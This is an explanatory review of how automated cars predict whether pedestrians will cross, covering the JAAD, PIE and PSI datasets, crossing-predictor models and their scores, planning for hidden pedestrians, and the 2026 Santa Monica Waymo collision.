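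York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* page lists 2,786 pedestrians. The team tagged the behaviour of the 686 who seemed to intend to cross or were close to the kerb, and classed the other 2,100 as bystanders. Of the tagged pedestrians, 495 cross and 191 do not. Tagged pedestrians were on average 6 to 20 metres from the car, and bystanders 20 to 45 metres. Later researchers test on either the tagged group alone, called JAAD-beh, or all the pedestrians, called JAAD-all.

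JAAD also has an intention label, but it has little to do with intention. According to Rasouli and Kotseruba, annotators assigned "no intention to cross" to every bystander and "intention to cross" to everyone else. Both researchers helped create JAAD, but they don't use the label in their own experiments because of its obvious bias.

### PIE: what observers thought people wanted

The same laboratory built PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) to provide a better label. A dashboard camera recorded more than six hours of driving in downtown Toronto, all in daytime and sunny or overcast weather. The video is continuous, so the average pedestrian stays in view for about 13 seconds, compared with four in JAAD. PIE also includes the car's exact speed, while JAAD has only categories such as "moving slow".

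PIE covers 1,842 pedestrians who were close enough to the road to interact with the car. Each has an action label and an intention score. For the scores, Rasouli and colleagues cut a clip of about three seconds for each person, ending 1.5 to 3 seconds before the person crossed or the car passed. Observers watched a clip once, with a red arrow marking the person, and answered the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale from a definite no to a definite yes. Five people in the laboratory rated every clip. Online workers in Canada and the United States added ten ratings per clip, bringing the total to 27,630 answers from more than 700 people.

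The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all raters agree perfectly. It was 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online. But these figures describe the reliability of an average of five or ten answers, and an average is steadier than one person's opinion. The standard formula for converting them to a single rater is

r₁ = rₖ / (k − (k − 1)·rₖ)

where k is the number of answers averaged and rₖ the published coefficient. It gives about 0.87 for one laboratory rater and 0.57 for one online rater, figures that the PIE paper does not report. The averaged score is therefore dependable, while one stranger's view of one pedestrian is much less so. The raters were most divided over people near the kerb who were busy with a phone or a companion, and over people near bus stops, who might have been waiting for a bus.

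Strong agreement means that observers read pedestrians in a similar way. It cannot establish that they read them correctly, because nobody asked the pedestrians.

According to York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page, 519 people intended to cross and did, 894 intended to cross and did not, and 429 did not intend to cross. So 63 per cent of the people who observers thought wanted to cross did not cross in front of the car. This is partly because observers judged whether a person wanted to cross the street at all, whereas the action label counts only crossings in front of the recording car. Someone who let the car pass and crossed behind it is labelled as not crossing.

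*Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) describes an extension called PIE++, for which five professional annotators gave reasons for the intentions of all 1,842 pedestrians, such as giving the car the right of way or ignoring it.

### PSI: intention that changes

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *PSI*, object that PIE captures one judgement at one moment, which researchers then commonly apply to the whole encounter. They borrow a distinction from philosophy between a future-directed intention, such as a general plan to cross the road, and a present-directed one, to cross now, which leads directly to action. The future-directed intention usually stays the same throughout an encounter, but the present-directed one can change within a second. They argue that most datasets mix the two.

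The label "pedestrian situated intent" covers only present-directed intentions. It means the intention to cross the car's path at a particular place before the car gets there.

The videos come from a study in which 110 drivers recorded the road ahead of their own cars for a year. Among more than 70,000 encounters with pedestrians, the researchers found over 3,000 potential conflicts, in which the car and pedestrian would have collided if both had kept the speed and direction they had at some moment. They randomly selected 196 of these and used a 15-second clip of each. A larger release, PSI 2.0, contains 204 videos.

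The 74 annotators held US driving licences and were aged 19 to 77. Between 9 and 24 of them labelled each video, frame by frame, as "cross", "not cross" or "not sure". Whenever they changed their answer, they had to explain why under headings for the pedestrian, other road users, the person's goal, the road and social norms. In one scene, annotators inferred that a pedestrian meant to cross because the person made eye contact with the driver and gestured. The paper reports an average of only 1.2 segments per annotator and encounter, which would mean that most annotators kept one answer throughout. However, its totals are also compatible with a higher average.

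To measure disagreement, Jing and colleagues took the share of annotators who did not choose the most popular answer at a given moment. This share averaged below 20 per cent in more than 58 per cent of scenes, but in over 30 per cent of cases it exceeded 50 per cent at some point, meaning no answer had a majority. These figures are not comparable with PIE's result, which looks much better, because PIE also contains many people who plainly did or did not want to cross. PSI contains only potential conflicts and follows them at every moment, including the ambiguous ones. It also keeps every annotator's answers, so a model can learn where people disagree.

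### One pedestrian, three labels

Suppose a woman wants to reach a shop across the street. She walks to the kerb, sees a car approaching at 30 mph and stops. The car drives past without slowing, and she crosses behind it.

| Label | What it records | Her label |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing action (JAAD, PIE) | Whether she crossed in front of the recording car | Not crossing |
| Intention (PIE) | Whether observers think she wants to cross the street | Wants to cross |
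| Situated intent (PSI) | Whether annotators think she means, at this moment, to cross before the car arrives | Perhaps "cross" or "not sure" while she walks, then "not cross" |

Each label is correct by its own definition, but a planner needs to know what she will do if the car behaves differently. She stopped because the car kept coming. Kotseruba and colleagues describe a woman in a similar position who approached the kerb looking at her phone, then looked up and slowed because a car was moving towards her. When the car slowed, she sped up and crossed. Her action is recorded as "crossing", and the main difference between the two cases may have been how the driver behaved.

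The planner therefore needs at least two probabilities for the woman at the kerb: that she steps out if the car keeps its speed (perhaps 0.02), and that she steps out if it brakes (perhaps 0.7). With both, the car can continue while tracking her, or slow down and prepare to wait. A single crossing probability blends the two in proportions that depend on how the recorded drivers behaved. The intention label does not depend on the driver, but it doesn't indicate whether continuing is safe, since most people in PIE who wanted to cross did not step in front of the car. The planner also needs an estimate of whether she has noticed the car. JAAD and PIE tag where pedestrians look, but each recorded encounter happened once, with one driver, so it cannot supply both probabilities.

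### Choices that change the result

Researchers who agree on a label can still get different results from the same videos, depending on how they cut each pedestrian's track into samples. A sample has an observation window, which the model sees, then a gap before the event. The length of this gap is called the time to event. The usual window is about half a second, or 15 frames, and ends one to two seconds before the event. This protocol comes from the *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* by Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2021). Rasouli and Kotseruba later extended the gap to three seconds.

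Predictions usually come one to two seconds before a pedestrian's first step into the road. One second is just enough for a car travelling at 30 mph. In a controlled stop, the car covers the distance it would have travelled in 2.3 seconds at its original speed, and the pedestrian takes 1.3 seconds to get from the kerb to the middle of the near lane. At 45 mph, the stopping distance is equal to about 3.2 seconds of travel, so the car needs almost two seconds' notice, near the top of the usual range.

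For people who cross, the event is the frame in which they start. People who do not cross have no such moment, so PIE and JAAD use the last frame in which they are visible, when the car is often about to pass them. A model could learn that somebody moving towards the edge of the picture is unlikely to cross, without learning anything about what the person wants. An automated car could not time its predictions this way, because it doesn't know in advance when a pedestrian will leave the picture.

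*GTransPDM* (2024) presents a crossing predictor whose results depended on both the time left before the event and the length of the observation window. On PIE, results improved quickly as the event came closer, while on JAAD-all they improved only just before it. Longer observation windows kept improving results on JAAD, but on PIE they helped at first and then made results worse. The paper suggests that people in downtown Toronto, where PIE was filmed, change their behaviour unpredictably before crossing, so older observations mislead the model. That is plausible, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

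The mix of pedestrians matters even more. The table uses York University's counts to show how accurate a model would be if it ignored the video and always gave the more common answer.

| Data and label | Share of "yes" labels | Accuracy of always giving the common answer |
|---|---|---|
| JAAD-beh, crossing action | 72% | 72% ("crosses") |
| JAAD-all, crossing action | 18% | 82% ("does not cross") |
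| PIE, crossing action | 28% | 72% ("does not cross") |
| PIE, intention | 77% | 77% ("wants to cross") |

The exact shares depend on how the sequences are sampled. *Bifold and Semantic Reasoning for Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020) reports 995 crossings among 3,980 training sequences from PIE, and 807 among 3,955 from JAAD. Researchers compensate for the imbalance by weighting errors on the rarer class more heavily during training, as Landry and Akhloufi do, or by reporting balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class.

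Both versions of JAAD contain the same 495 people who cross, but JAAD-all adds roughly 2,100 bystanders, so crossing is the usual label in the smaller version and a rare one in JAAD-all. *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) describes the bystanders as visible pedestrians who are away from the road and not crossing. Including them is realistic, because an automated car constantly sees such people and must not brake for them. But most are easy to rule out by distance alone, so a high score on JAAD-all may reveal little about how a model judges a person at the kerb. PIE leaves out people who could not interact with the car. PSI contains only potential conflicts, which researchers selected from tens of thousands of encounters, so a high score on it doesn't show that a model can ignore the uneventful ones.

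### Is intention worth estimating separately?

A planner has to keep the car away from where people will be. If a model can predict that directly, a separate estimate of what they intend to do may add nothing.

Rasouli and colleagues argue that position forecasts depend on movement already in progress. Such forecasts are of little use for a person standing at a junction, and can wrongly predict that somebody who steps off the kerb to look for a bus will cross. Knowing intentions would also let the car filter out irrelevant pedestrians. The observers' judgements support this, since in the 2019 count only 2 of the 432 people they judged not to want to cross did cross, compared with 28 per cent of pedestrians overall. Jing and colleagues add that knowing intentions should help with longer forecasts and sudden changes of behaviour.

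Models have not matched the observers. In 2019, Rasouli and colleagues' model estimated intention with 79 per cent accuracy, hardly better than the 77 per cent in the table, though that share may differ in their test set. Rasouli and Kotseruba's four models were 70 to 76 per cent accurate at choosing between "crossing", "not crossing" and "unsure", on a test set in which 75 per cent of the samples were "crossing". Their results for PedFormer, one of the four, imply that when trained on intention and action together it recognised only about 31 per cent of the samples in which observers saw no wish to cross. Using it as a filter would therefore leave most of these people on the planner's list.

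Estimating intention has not improved position forecasts much either. When Rasouli and colleagues added estimated intention to their path-prediction model, its mean squared error over 1.5 seconds fell by 4 per cent. Adding an estimate of the car's own future speed instead reduced the error by 10 per cent, and using both reduced it by a further 2 per cent. But 1.5 seconds is a short horizon, and an average over all pedestrians can hide a large gain for the few who suddenly step out. Jing and colleagues' path model, which uses an intent estimate, beat its competitors on PSI, but it also differed from them in other ways.

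*TrajFusionNet* takes the rival approach and does not represent what the pedestrian wants. It forecasts the pedestrian's position and the car's speed over the next two seconds, then uses these forecasts to predict whether the person will cross.

Rasouli and Kotseruba's 2024 paper is the fullest recent defence of keeping intention and action prediction separate. PedFormer got both right in 63 per cent of samples, only the action right in 23 per cent and only the intention right in 11 per cent. They conclude that the two tasks can complement each other. The 11 per cent is weaker support for this than it seems, because about 70 per cent of those samples show people who wanted to cross and did. A model that predicts "wants to cross" most of the time will get their intention right even if it is poor at telling who wants to cross.

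They also found that PedFormer's average precision for crossing actions (1 is perfect) dropped from 0.95 when the car was stationary to 0.16 when it was travelling above 30 km/h. For intention, it fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. They interpret this as a sign that intention depends little on the car's behaviour, which fits their definition. But part of the drop for crossing actions occurs because average precision tends to fall when the event is rare. Only 25 of the 692 samples at the highest speeds show a crossing, compared with 792 of 1,002 at a standstill.

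An intention estimate would be most useful for people who are standing still, but PedFormer estimated their intention less well, with an average precision of 0.42, compared with 0.54 for people who were walking.

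## How crossing predictors work and how well they do

Most crossing predictors use about half a second of dashboard video to estimate the probability that a tracked pedestrian will start to cross in front of the car one to two seconds later.

### From half a second of video to a probability

The simplest input is the pedestrian's bounding box, given as four numbers per frame for the positions of two opposite corners. Over the usual 16 frames, these numbers show whether the person is drifting towards the road. They also reflect the car's speed, because the box grows as the car approaches.

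A second neural network can add body pose as an input. Rahman and colleagues' ADAPT model uses 17 points on the body. Head direction is rarely a separate input, but *ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to sort pedestrians into left-facing and right-facing groups, since people who face the same way often cross together. Models take in the surroundings as a crop of the picture around the person, as the whole frame, or as a segmentation map, which labels every pixel as road, pavement and so on. The last common input is the car's own speed.

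The model then has to combine, or fuse, these inputs. In late fusion, a separate network condenses each input into a short list of numbers and a final layer merges the lists. In hierarchical fusion, the network adds the inputs one after another. Many models also use attention, a calculation that gives each frame or input a weight depending on the case at hand. The merged result is a single number z, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability:

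p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Researchers usually count an output of 0.5 or more as a prediction of crossing, but an output of exactly 0.5 rarely means the chance is 50%. Because crossings are rarer than non-crossings, Rahman and colleagues weight each sample in inverse proportion to how common its class is. If a fifth of the samples are crossings, an error on a crossing counts four times as much as an error on a non-crossing. With this weighting, an ideal model would output 0.5 for a person whose real chance of crossing was 0.2. A planner would have to convert the output back before using it as a probability.

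### From recurrent networks to language models

According to Landry and Akhloufi, the first crossing predictors were probabilistic models or standard classifiers with hand-designed inputs. Early deep-learning models applied convolutional networks, which detect patterns in images, to the area around the pedestrian. Recurrent networks made it possible to track changes over time, because they process frames in order and retain information from earlier ones. SF-GRU (2020) stacks several recurrent networks and adds the most complex inputs first. *Multi-Modal Hybrid Architecture for Pedestrian Action Prediction* (2020) describes a model that uses convolutional layers for the images, recurrent networks for the movement of pedestrian and car, and two attention modules to weight the results.

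The 2021 benchmark of Kotseruba and colleagues gave the field a common test, with fixed data splits, a fixed observation window and public code. The same paper introduced PCPA, a model with a recurrent branch for each type of motion data, one attention step to weight the frames and another to weight the inputs.

Transformers then replaced many of the recurrent networks. They compare all frames with each other directly instead of passing a memory from one frame to the next. *CAPformer* (Lorenzo, Alonso and colleagues, 2021) was an early example. Other models represent the scene as a graph, with pedestrians, vehicles and parts of the road as nodes and their relations as links.

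ESIA combines a graph with a penalty for each possible answer. For every pedestrian, one part of the network estimates the probability of crossing from the person's appearance and movement, and another estimates whether the surroundings favour crossing. Each estimate adds a penalty of −log(probability) to a label, so less likely labels get larger penalties. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a lone pedestrian scores 0.36 on the first estimate and 0.22 on the second. Ignoring the weights that the model puts on each part, the penalty is about 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 for "crossing" and 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7 for "not crossing", so the lower total gives "not crossing". When several people are present, the model adds a penalty for each pair whose labels contradict the predicted relation between them. It then picks the set of labels with the lowest total, so clear evidence about one person can correct a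 doubtful estimate of a companion.

TrajFusionNet forecasts the path first, as described earlier. Its successor, TrajFusionNet+, has three branches, which Landry and Akhloufi train in stages:

- The sequence branch receives the observed boxes and speeds and forecasts the next 60 frames, or two seconds, in one pass. A second transformer then processes the past and the forecast together.
- The visual branch draws the observed and forecast boxes onto four of the video frames, so that an image network can relate the path to the kerb, the crossing and the traffic.
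- The new graph branch places the pedestrian at the centre of a star. Seven links give the distance and angle to the two largest other pedestrians, two points on the road, the nearest pavement and the two largest vehicles.

Vision-language models, which accept images and text and answer in text, are the newest approach. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) lists several ways to use them: questioning a general model without further training, refining the prompt, feeding the model's internal features to a smaller classifier, and having the model label training data. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) describes the first of these, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on raw video.

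*NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) asked two general models and five people to predict whether a pedestrian would cross in 115 two-second clips filmed at night in six cities. The people were right 88 per cent of the time, ChatGPT 5.5 79 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60 per cent. Only 32 of the clips show a crossing, so always answering "no" would have scored 72 per cent, 12 points more than Gemini. The task was easier than the usual benchmark in one respect, because each clip ran right up to the moment when the person did or did not step out. Newer general models may do better, and the study did not test any purpose-built crossing predictor.

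Ashayer and colleagues report that a small transformer beat vision-language models on PSI 1.0, with an F1 score (explained below) of 0.90, but it reached only 0.78 on the larger PSI 2.0. Its cues about gaze and hesitation come from the annotators' written explanations of their own labels, which a car would not have, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would perform on the road.

### What the scores measure

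Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. The table compares a model that never predicts a crossing with TrajFusionNet+ on a hypothetical test set of 1,000 samples, 200 of which show someone who crosses. That is roughly the mix in JAAD-all, the version of JAAD with bystanders. The TrajFusionNet+ results are based on its published scores.

| | Never predicts a crossing | TrajFusionNet+ |
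|---|---|---|
| Crossings found, of 200 | 0 | 164 |
| False alarms, of 800 | 0 | 88 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 88% |
| Hit rate | 0 | 0.82 |
| Precision | none | 0.65 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.73 |

Eight points of accuracy separate a useless model from one that finds four crossings in five. The hit rate is the share of real crossings that the model finds. Machine-learning papers call it recall, which has nothing to do with a manufacturer's recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, so here about one alarm in three is false. F1 combines the two:

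F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on the 0.5 threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher output than a randomly chosen non-crosser, so an AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The next table gives published scores. The ADAPT and ESIA rows come from the papers that introduced them, and the others from Landry and Akhloufi.

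| Model | PIE accuracy | PIE AUC | PIE F1 | JAAD-all accuracy | JAAD-all AUC | JAAD-all F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF-GRU (2020) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| PCPA (2021 benchmark) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| PedFormer (2023) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| ADAPT (2026) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| ESIA (2026) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
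| TrajFusionNet+ (2026) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Scores have risen since 2020, but the current models are too close to rank because published scores for the same model vary by more than the gaps between models. For example, PCPA's F1 on JAAD-all is 0.57 in Landry and Akhloufi's table, 0.52 in Rahman and colleagues' and 0.68 in Wu and colleagues'.

PedFormer has the highest accuracy on JAAD-all, but its hit rate is 0.46, so it misses more than half of the crossings. Its published figures are consistent with each other only if about 9 per cent of its test samples were crossings. That is half the usual share, which would by itself raise accuracy. In Rahman and colleagues' table for PIE, MTMGN and Dual-STGAT have the highest F1 scores, 0.92 and 0.91. With accuracies of 0.90 and 0.86, those scores are possible only if 70 to 80 per cent of the samples were positive. Their developers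 may have counted "not crossing" as the positive class.

Scores are much lower on JAAD-beh, which has no bystanders. TrajFusionNet reaches an AUC of 0.68 there, and ADAPT and ESIA reach 0.70. TrajFusionNet's F1 is 0.82, but a model that always predicted a crossing would get 0.77, because crossings make up about 63 per cent of the test samples, judging by the published figures. Much of the success on JAAD-all therefore probably comes from ruling out bystanders.

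### Which inputs carry the signal

Researchers test how much an input matters by removing it and retraining the model, or by scrambling it and measuring how much worse the trained model does. Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues scrambled the inputs of five models on PIE in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024). They swapped values only between samples from similar situations, such as two junctions with a green light, because swapping across all situations would have distorted the results.

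Scrambling the bounding boxes lowered accuracy by an average of 9.1 per cent. Scrambling the car's speed lowered it by 5.1 per cent, scrambling the picture around the pedestrian by 4.7 per cent, and scrambling body pose by only 1.3 per cent. The order was much the same for all five models, although their designs differ widely. The result for pose contradicts several studies that found it very useful. Azarmi and colleagues suggest that pose estimates are too often wrong for people who are distant or partly hidden. Pose mattered more when the car was stationary.

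Landry and Akhloufi's removal tests give similar results. Without the car's speed, the F1 of TrajFusionNet+ on PIE fell from 0.87 to 0.81. Without the forecast path in the sequence branch, it was 0.84. On JAAD-all, removing the boxes drawn onto the images lowered F1 the most, from 0.73 to 0.64.

Removing the new graph branch lowered the score by only 0.01 on either dataset, and the branch is slow to run. TrajFusionNet needs 12 milliseconds per prediction on a consumer graphics card, while TrajFusionNet+ needs 197, mostly to compute segmentation maps. A car at 30 mph travels 2.6 metres in 197 milliseconds. A lighter segmentation network cuts the total to 88 milliseconds with almost no loss in performance.

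Models that depend on boxes and paths do badly when the person has hardly moved. In one clip from the PIE dataset, the car stopped at a zebra crossing to let other people cross. A pedestrian who had been nearly still, near the crossing but not at it, then quickly cut across the road. TrajFusionNet had predicted that this person would not cross.

### The recording driver's reaction

The car's speed is a useful input partly because people drove all the cars in PIE and JAAD, and drivers slow down when they see someone about to cross. This is a problem because a model can predict a crossing from the driver's reaction without detecting anything about the pedestrian.

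Azarmi and colleagues trained a model on the car's speed alone. On the PIE dataset it reached an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.74, better than the published scores of SF-GRU, which also uses the pedestrian's bounding box and pose and the camera image. Most of the crossings in PIE happened while the car was stationary or moving slowly. Azarmi and colleagues, citing Lorenzo and colleagues, conclude that such a model seems to learn the driver's behaviour rather than the pedestrian's.

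Pedestrians also step out because a car is slowing, and a good forecast should take that into account. In a recording, this looks the same as a driver slowing for someone who was already about to cross.

The difference matters when software does the driving, because the planner slows the car when the predictor expects a crossing, but a predictor that relies on speed expects a crossing mainly when the car is already slowing. If neither acts first, the predictor takes the car's steady speed as evidence that nobody will step out. PIE contains some cases of this kind. In 17 test samples a pedestrian crossed while the car was accelerating, and the five models recognised between 12 and 41 per cent of them. In 28 samples the person crossed while the car had a green light, mostly as it turned into the road they were crossing, and the models recognised 21 to 46 per cent. The samples are few, but these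 are the crossings for which a warning would be most useful. Azarmi and colleagues also used a warning time of half a second, shorter than in the usual benchmark, which should have made the task easier.

Replacing speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian shrinks did not improve scores, and it made the models only somewhat less sensitive to swapped values. This is not surprising, because for a person standing ahead of the car that rate is nearly the same as the car's speed. Bounding boxes have a similar weakness, since they also reflect the car's motion. In one JAAD clip, the recording car turned at a junction, which made a pedestrian walking along the roadside appear to move sideways across the picture, and TrajFusionNet predicted a crossing.

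Vision-language models may have the same problem. In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) added the car's speed, its changes over time and explicit timing to the prompts, which raised accuracy by up to 19.8 per cent. Their datasets included JAAD and PIE, so some of that gain probably comes from the drivers' reactions to pedestrians.

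Landry and Akhloufi's test protocol for TrajFusionNet+ leaves out speed entirely, for the practical reason that JAAD records it only in categories. They train one model on PIE and JAAD-all together and then test it on each. Their other results can be used to separate the effect of removing speed from that of mixing the datasets.

| TrajFusionNet+, F1 score | PIE | JAAD-all |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same dataset, with speed | 0.87 | 0.73 |
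| Trained on the same dataset, without speed | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Trained on both datasets, without speed | 0.77 | 0.65 |

On PIE, more than half of the fall comes from losing the speed input. On JAAD-all, most of it comes from the mixed training, which fits Landry and Akhloufi's suspicion that models tuned to one dataset overfit, or learn its peculiarities. Among the older models, PCPA's F1 fell by about as much as TrajFusionNet+'s, while a 2022 recurrent model labelled every JAAD-all sample as a crossing and had an accuracy of 0.20.

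TrajFusionNet+ had the best F1 on the combined data. Its lead over its predecessor on PIE is hard to judge because the table lists identical scores for the original TrajFusionNet and PCPA on all five measures, which may be a copying error. This test was also easier than the 2022 test that trained models on one dataset and tested them on the other, since TrajFusionNet+ was trained on footage from both sets of streets.

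### What a second or two is worth

A warning lets the car brake gently instead of hard. Suppose the car would reach a pedestrian just as that person, after stepping off the kerb, gets to the middle of the lane 1.3 seconds later. With a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes act, the deceleration needed to stop in time is

a = v / (2(w + 1))

where v is the speed in metres per second and w the warning in seconds before the first step.

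| Speed | No warning | One second | Two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 4.5 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 30 mph | 6.7 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² |
| 40 mph | 8.9 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

As estimated earlier, a one-second warning is enough for a controlled stop at 30 mph. At 40 mph, a car with no warning could not stop in time even with the hard braking assumed earlier (7 m/s²), but a two-second warning would allow a comfortable stop. Slow software reduces the benefit. If TrajFusionNet+ took its full 0.2 seconds, the braking needed at 30 mph with a one-second warning would rise from 3.4 to 3.7 m/s². *MTF-Net* (2026) extends the test to warnings of up to four seconds, which would allow gentler braking but give the pedestrian more time to change their mind.

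The warning looks more dependable on the benchmark than it would be in traffic, where a car must repeatedly score every visible pedestrian.

False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when crossings are rare. In the worked example above, TrajFusionNet+ raised an alarm for 11 per cent of the people who did not cross. If only 20 of 1,000 pedestrians stepped out, the model would find about 16 of them and raise some 108 false alarms, so about one alarm in eight would be right. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because many people on a pavement are easier to rule out than those in the dataset.

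How disruptive a false alarm is depends on how the planner responds. Slowing from 30 to 20 mph at 2 m/s² and then returning to 30 at 1.5 m/s² loses about 0.9 seconds. Braking hard at every false alarm would be intolerable, and Uber had delayed emergency braking because of this worry. A sensible planner would therefore slow gently when a crossing is moderately likely and brake hard only on stronger evidence. To do this, it needs reliable probabilities more than a yes-or-no prediction.

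It is unclear whether any car in service uses a separate crossing predictor. Landry and Akhloufi, Rahman and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all tested their models on recorded video, not in a car that acted on the predictions. The NTSB's reports on Uber's test cars are a rare public description of how a working system predicted crossing. That system treated crossing as one of a pedestrian's possible goals when it forecast their path. If a forecaster outputs several paths with probabilities, the planner can get the probability of crossing by adding up those of the paths that enter the road. The paths also show where the person would be and when, which a crossing probability alone does not.

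## Pedestrians the car cannot see yet

Crossing predictors need a pedestrian to be on camera for about half a second. A child hidden behind a parked van has no bounding box, track or label for them to use. To allow for hidden pedestrians, the software has to work out which parts of the street are hidden from its sensors and what could come out of them.

### From hidden space to a speed limit

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) defines hidden space as every part of the map that contains no known object and lies outside the sensors' view. With lidar, a neural network typically finds the objects. Ray casting finds the areas hidden behind them by following straight lines out from the sensor until they hit something.

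The software can then assume that somebody is standing just inside a shadow and is about to come out at a plausible speed u. If they have to cover a sideways distance w to reach the car's path, they get there after w/u seconds. The worst moment for them to appear is when the car, travelling at speed v, would reach the same point at the same instant. The car is then v·w/u away. If they appear earlier, it has more room, and if they appear later, its front has already passed. The car can therefore always stop in time if its stopping distance, calculated as before, fits into that space:

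v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ v·w/u

Dividing by v and rearranging gives the highest safe speed:

v ≤ 2a·(w/u − t)

This assumes that the sensors detect the person as soon as he or she clears the parked vehicle, and it ignores people who run into the side of the car. The table uses the same emergency stop as before (a 0.3-second delay, then braking at 7 m/s²) and speeds of 1.4 m/s for a person walking and 3 m/s for a child running.

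| | 17 mph | 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 6.4 m | 12.3 m |
| Time to cover that distance without braking | 0.84 s | 1.1 s |
| Sideways gap needed if the person walks | 1.2 m | 1.5 m |
| Sideways gap needed if the person runs | 2.5 m | 3.3 m |

Suppose the car passes a row of parked cars with a gap of 1.5 metres. If anyone who comes out from behind them will be walking, it can drive at up to 24 mph. If a child might run out, the limit falls to 6 mph, and even that relies on an emergency stop. With the gentler braking of a controlled stop, 3.4 m/s², the limit for a running child is 3 mph, which is walking pace.

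### Why the car cannot always assume the worst

A car takes 18 seconds to cover a 200-metre street at 25 mph and 75 seconds at 6 mph. To allow for pedestrians it cannot see, it would have to drive at the lower speed on every street with parked cars, at three in the morning as well as at the start of the school day. Wang, Jia and colleagues note that a car that had to be certain of avoiding everyone might be unable to move until it had seen the whole hidden area.

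They therefore set a tolerated risk, ε, and require the probability of staying safe over a fixed period to exceed 1 − ε. A simplified version for a single parked car is

P(someone comes out) × P(collision at speed v, if someone comes out) ≤ ε

If the tolerance were 1 in 10,000, an invented figure, and the chance that someone runs out were 1 in 100,000, the condition would hold at any speed. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 because a school is about to open, the car would have to slow down until it would avoid the person in at least nine cases out of ten. The chance that someone runs out depends on place, time and context, and it is the harder of the two factors to estimate, because a car can drive past thousands of parked vehicles without anyone running out.

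To estimate the overall risk, Wang, Jia and colleagues simulate many short drives from the car's present position and speed. The simulated car drives normally until a pedestrian comes into view, then brakes hard, and the share of drives without a collision is the estimated probability of safety. When this probability falls below 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated risk, the controller may choose only actions that raise it. They prove that the car then stays within the tolerated risk, provided the model of how pedestrians appear and move is right. They tested the method at junctions with a blocked view in CARLA, a driving simulator, and report that it balanced safety and speed better than several existing methods.

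*DRIFT* (2026) describes a map of risk that changes over time. Risk builds up in a hidden area while the area grows, and the software clears it when the area comes back into view. The map starts at zero everywhere so that it reflects only evidence from the scene, namely other vehicles, hidden areas and conflicting routes. A nearby school or the time of day would therefore not raise the risk by itself.

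Other planners always have an emergency maneuver available. The one in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) can always switch to full braking after one 0.2-second planning cycle. The paper compares three versions of the planner in simulations of a car approaching the crest of a hill, with either a clear road or a stationary vehicle on the far side. One version accounted only for visible obstacles. Another added a filter that checked for collisions with possible hidden objects. The proposed version slowed down early, so the filter never had to intervene, and the car could still stop when the hidden vehicle came into view.

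Hidden pedestrians are harder to plan for than hidden vehicles, which mostly keep to lanes. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that performed well at junctions with a blocked view, in simulation and on a real vehicle. It assumes that hidden vehicles stay in their lanes, and the paper lists hidden pedestrians among the cases the planner cannot yet handle reliably.

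Test scores can also mislead, because a car that drives very slowly everywhere will look safe. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) reports that a planner that ignored hidden areas did worst on every measure. Another method got a better risk score than the paper's own, possibly because it drove slowly and the score penalises speed in risky places. The paper's method did better on time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction.

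### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is the fullest official account and draws on video from a school camera and from the car.

The car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left onto 24th Street and was heading north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the southbound lane, on the car's left. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV that stood between her and the approaching car. The car braked but hit her with the right end of its front, so she had crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

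NHTSA opened its investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which reports that the child had run from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB's later account, which describes a queue of cars at a stop sign instead, is based on video and is probably more accurate. In both accounts, stopped cars hid the road beside a school at drop-off time.

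According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement does not name the model, though Waymo had published peer-reviewed methods for such comparisons, announced in *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022).

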